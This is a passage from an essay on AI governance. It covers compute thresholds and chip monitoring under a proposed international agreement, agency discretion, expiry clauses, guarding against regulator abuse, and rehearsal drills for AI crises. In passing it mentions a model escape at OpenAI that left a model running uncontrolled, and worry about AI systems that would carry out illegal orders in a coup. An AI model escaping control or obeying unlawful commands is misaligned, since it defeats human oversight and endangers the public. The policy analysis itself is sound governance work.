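None of these safeguards restrains developers abroad, and fear of those developers is one of the strongest arguments for weakening all of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The FRONTIER Act would begin to apply at 10²⁶, a hundred times the threshold for the proposed ban.

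Inspectors would check this by counting chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones through intelligence and records of power use, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two years to reach the banned amount of computation. A country that hid 50 groups of 16 and linked them efficiently could reach it in about two weeks, so inspectors would need to detect many small sites as well as any large one.

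Better algorithms would also let a cheat do more with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, though research is much harder to police than chips and restricting it would seriously harm scientific freedom. They admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", that inspections might leak secrets, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. The plan's least controversial part, knowing where the chips are, would be useful under almost any later agreement.

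### Rules that are hard to weaken are hard to fix

Protecting a rule from repeal by a hostile government also makes its mistakes harder to fix. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built the base for a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock use this example to argue that legislators should let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update its definition without a new statute.

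The same flexibility would let a captured agency exempt dangerous models by redefining which models the law covers. A legislature can reduce that risk by writing the law's purpose and the duty to report into the statute and leaving only the technical thresholds to the agency. The agency could tighten a threshold immediately, but any loosening would take effect only after a delay, with published reasons and an outside evaluator's opinion. These conditions could leave developers under an outdated rule, so the agency should also have to justify refusing to loosen one.

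Expiry dates can also defeat a safeguard. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends them so that a regime has to be justified again before it continues. But if a safeguard needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance each time, it has only a 41% chance of surviving four renewals. When Congress deadlocks, the side that prefers the default wins. Expiry therefore suits coercive powers, such as the power to order a model's suspension, because letting them lapse protects people from the state. Duties to inform, such as incident reporting, should continue until Congress votes to end them.

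### Strong enough to resist, strong enough to abuse

A regulator that can overrule the richest companies in the world could also ruin one for political reasons. To guard against this, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes limiting the purposes for which officials may use safety reports, keeping model weights and customer records out of those reports, and putting outsiders on an oversight board. These limits are worth having, but they would not stop a government that ignores the law.

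Some safeguards would help an abuser more than others, which is why Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They point out that the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, took or threatened the kind of swift action one might want in a real emergency. A team that is very good at testing models does much less harm in the wrong hands. Winter and Bullock also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. This would address part of the worry about AI-enabled coups, provided someone other than those officials tested the systems.

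### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock build on that distinction in "radical optionality", their plan for governments to prepare now but hold back heavy restrictions until they are clearly needed. The plan is radical in how much it would spend. They argue that if AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth funding. A $100 million programme with a 5% chance of success pays for itself on average if success is worth more than $2 billion.

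That argument is sound on money, but it is less useful for choosing between measures. Nearly any measure passes the test when the stakes are that high, and a government has a limited number of capable officials and limited political attention. The argument is also strong because the burden on companies is small. Under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months, and none objected to the basic idea. But the rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order behind it. Such measures are easy to adopt, but they are also easy to revoke unless a statute protects them.

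Critics attack the strategy from several sides:

- Those who expect catastrophe soon, including Scher and colleagues, think that waiting for clear signs means waiting too long.
- Libertarians fear that an agency with a new hammer will start to see nails. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* likewise sets out the harm that extraordinary powers over a new technology can do.
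- Supporters of private governance would rely on licensed private regulators competing for companies' business. Winter and Bullock reply that some public office would still have to license and supervise them.

Winter and Bullock answer the fear of abuse with oversight by elected officials in Congress and the White House. This is the weakest part of their case, because the White House can't check its own misuse of an agency. They published in April 2026, two months before the Slaughter ruling. A reader who replied to Bullock's later article argued that the ruling makes it very difficult to build the independent expert staff the strategy needs.

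An agency that spends years meeting developers with no rules to enforce may also come to share their view, as Olney predicted of the railway regulator. Someone must eventually decide to stop waiting, and a developer could avoid rules by preventing that decision. The strategy would be safer if a legislature funded the capacity now and stated in the same law which events, such as an escape like the one at OpenAI, would bring specified powers into force.

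### Rehearsing a failure

Watchdogs could practise for emergencies, as armies and hospitals do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes exercises in which one team stages a crisis and another responds. The scenarios include an insider stealing a model and several companies' models gaining a dangerous ability at once. Referees would record how long it takes someone to judge the seriousness of the reported crisis, whether anyone applies a remedy, and how honestly the company discloses the problem.

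The most useful drills would test the whole chain from discovery to enforcement. An outsider could, with the consent of a developer's board, plant a convincing fake test result showing that a model helps novices with a pathogen. The organisers would then watch whether an evaluator finds it, whether it reaches the directors, and whether anyone orders a halt. A drill in August 2026 might have revealed the hesitation that delayed OpenAI's response to its September alert, without a live model running uncontrolled.

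Drills can also test whether safeguards share a weakness by removing one support at a time. Organisers could repeat the exercise with the agency's head dismissed, then with the main funder withdrawn, then with the developer's records falsified. If the board, the evaluator and the regulator all miss the danger when the records are false, they count as a single check against that kind of deception.

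A few successful drills are weak evidence that a channel works. If it passes ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. Drills must also be unannounced, because staff who expect one will temporarily behave better.

Temptation is the hardest thing to rehearse in a drill. People who suspect they are in one assume that no fortune depends on their answer, and no president calls to pressure them. Organisers can add some real stakes by letting a drill delay an actual product launch by a day or two, and by hiring a team to lobby the officials involved as hard as the law allows. A company that won't accept a two-day delay in a test its own board approved is unlikely to accept a two-month delay in a real crisis.
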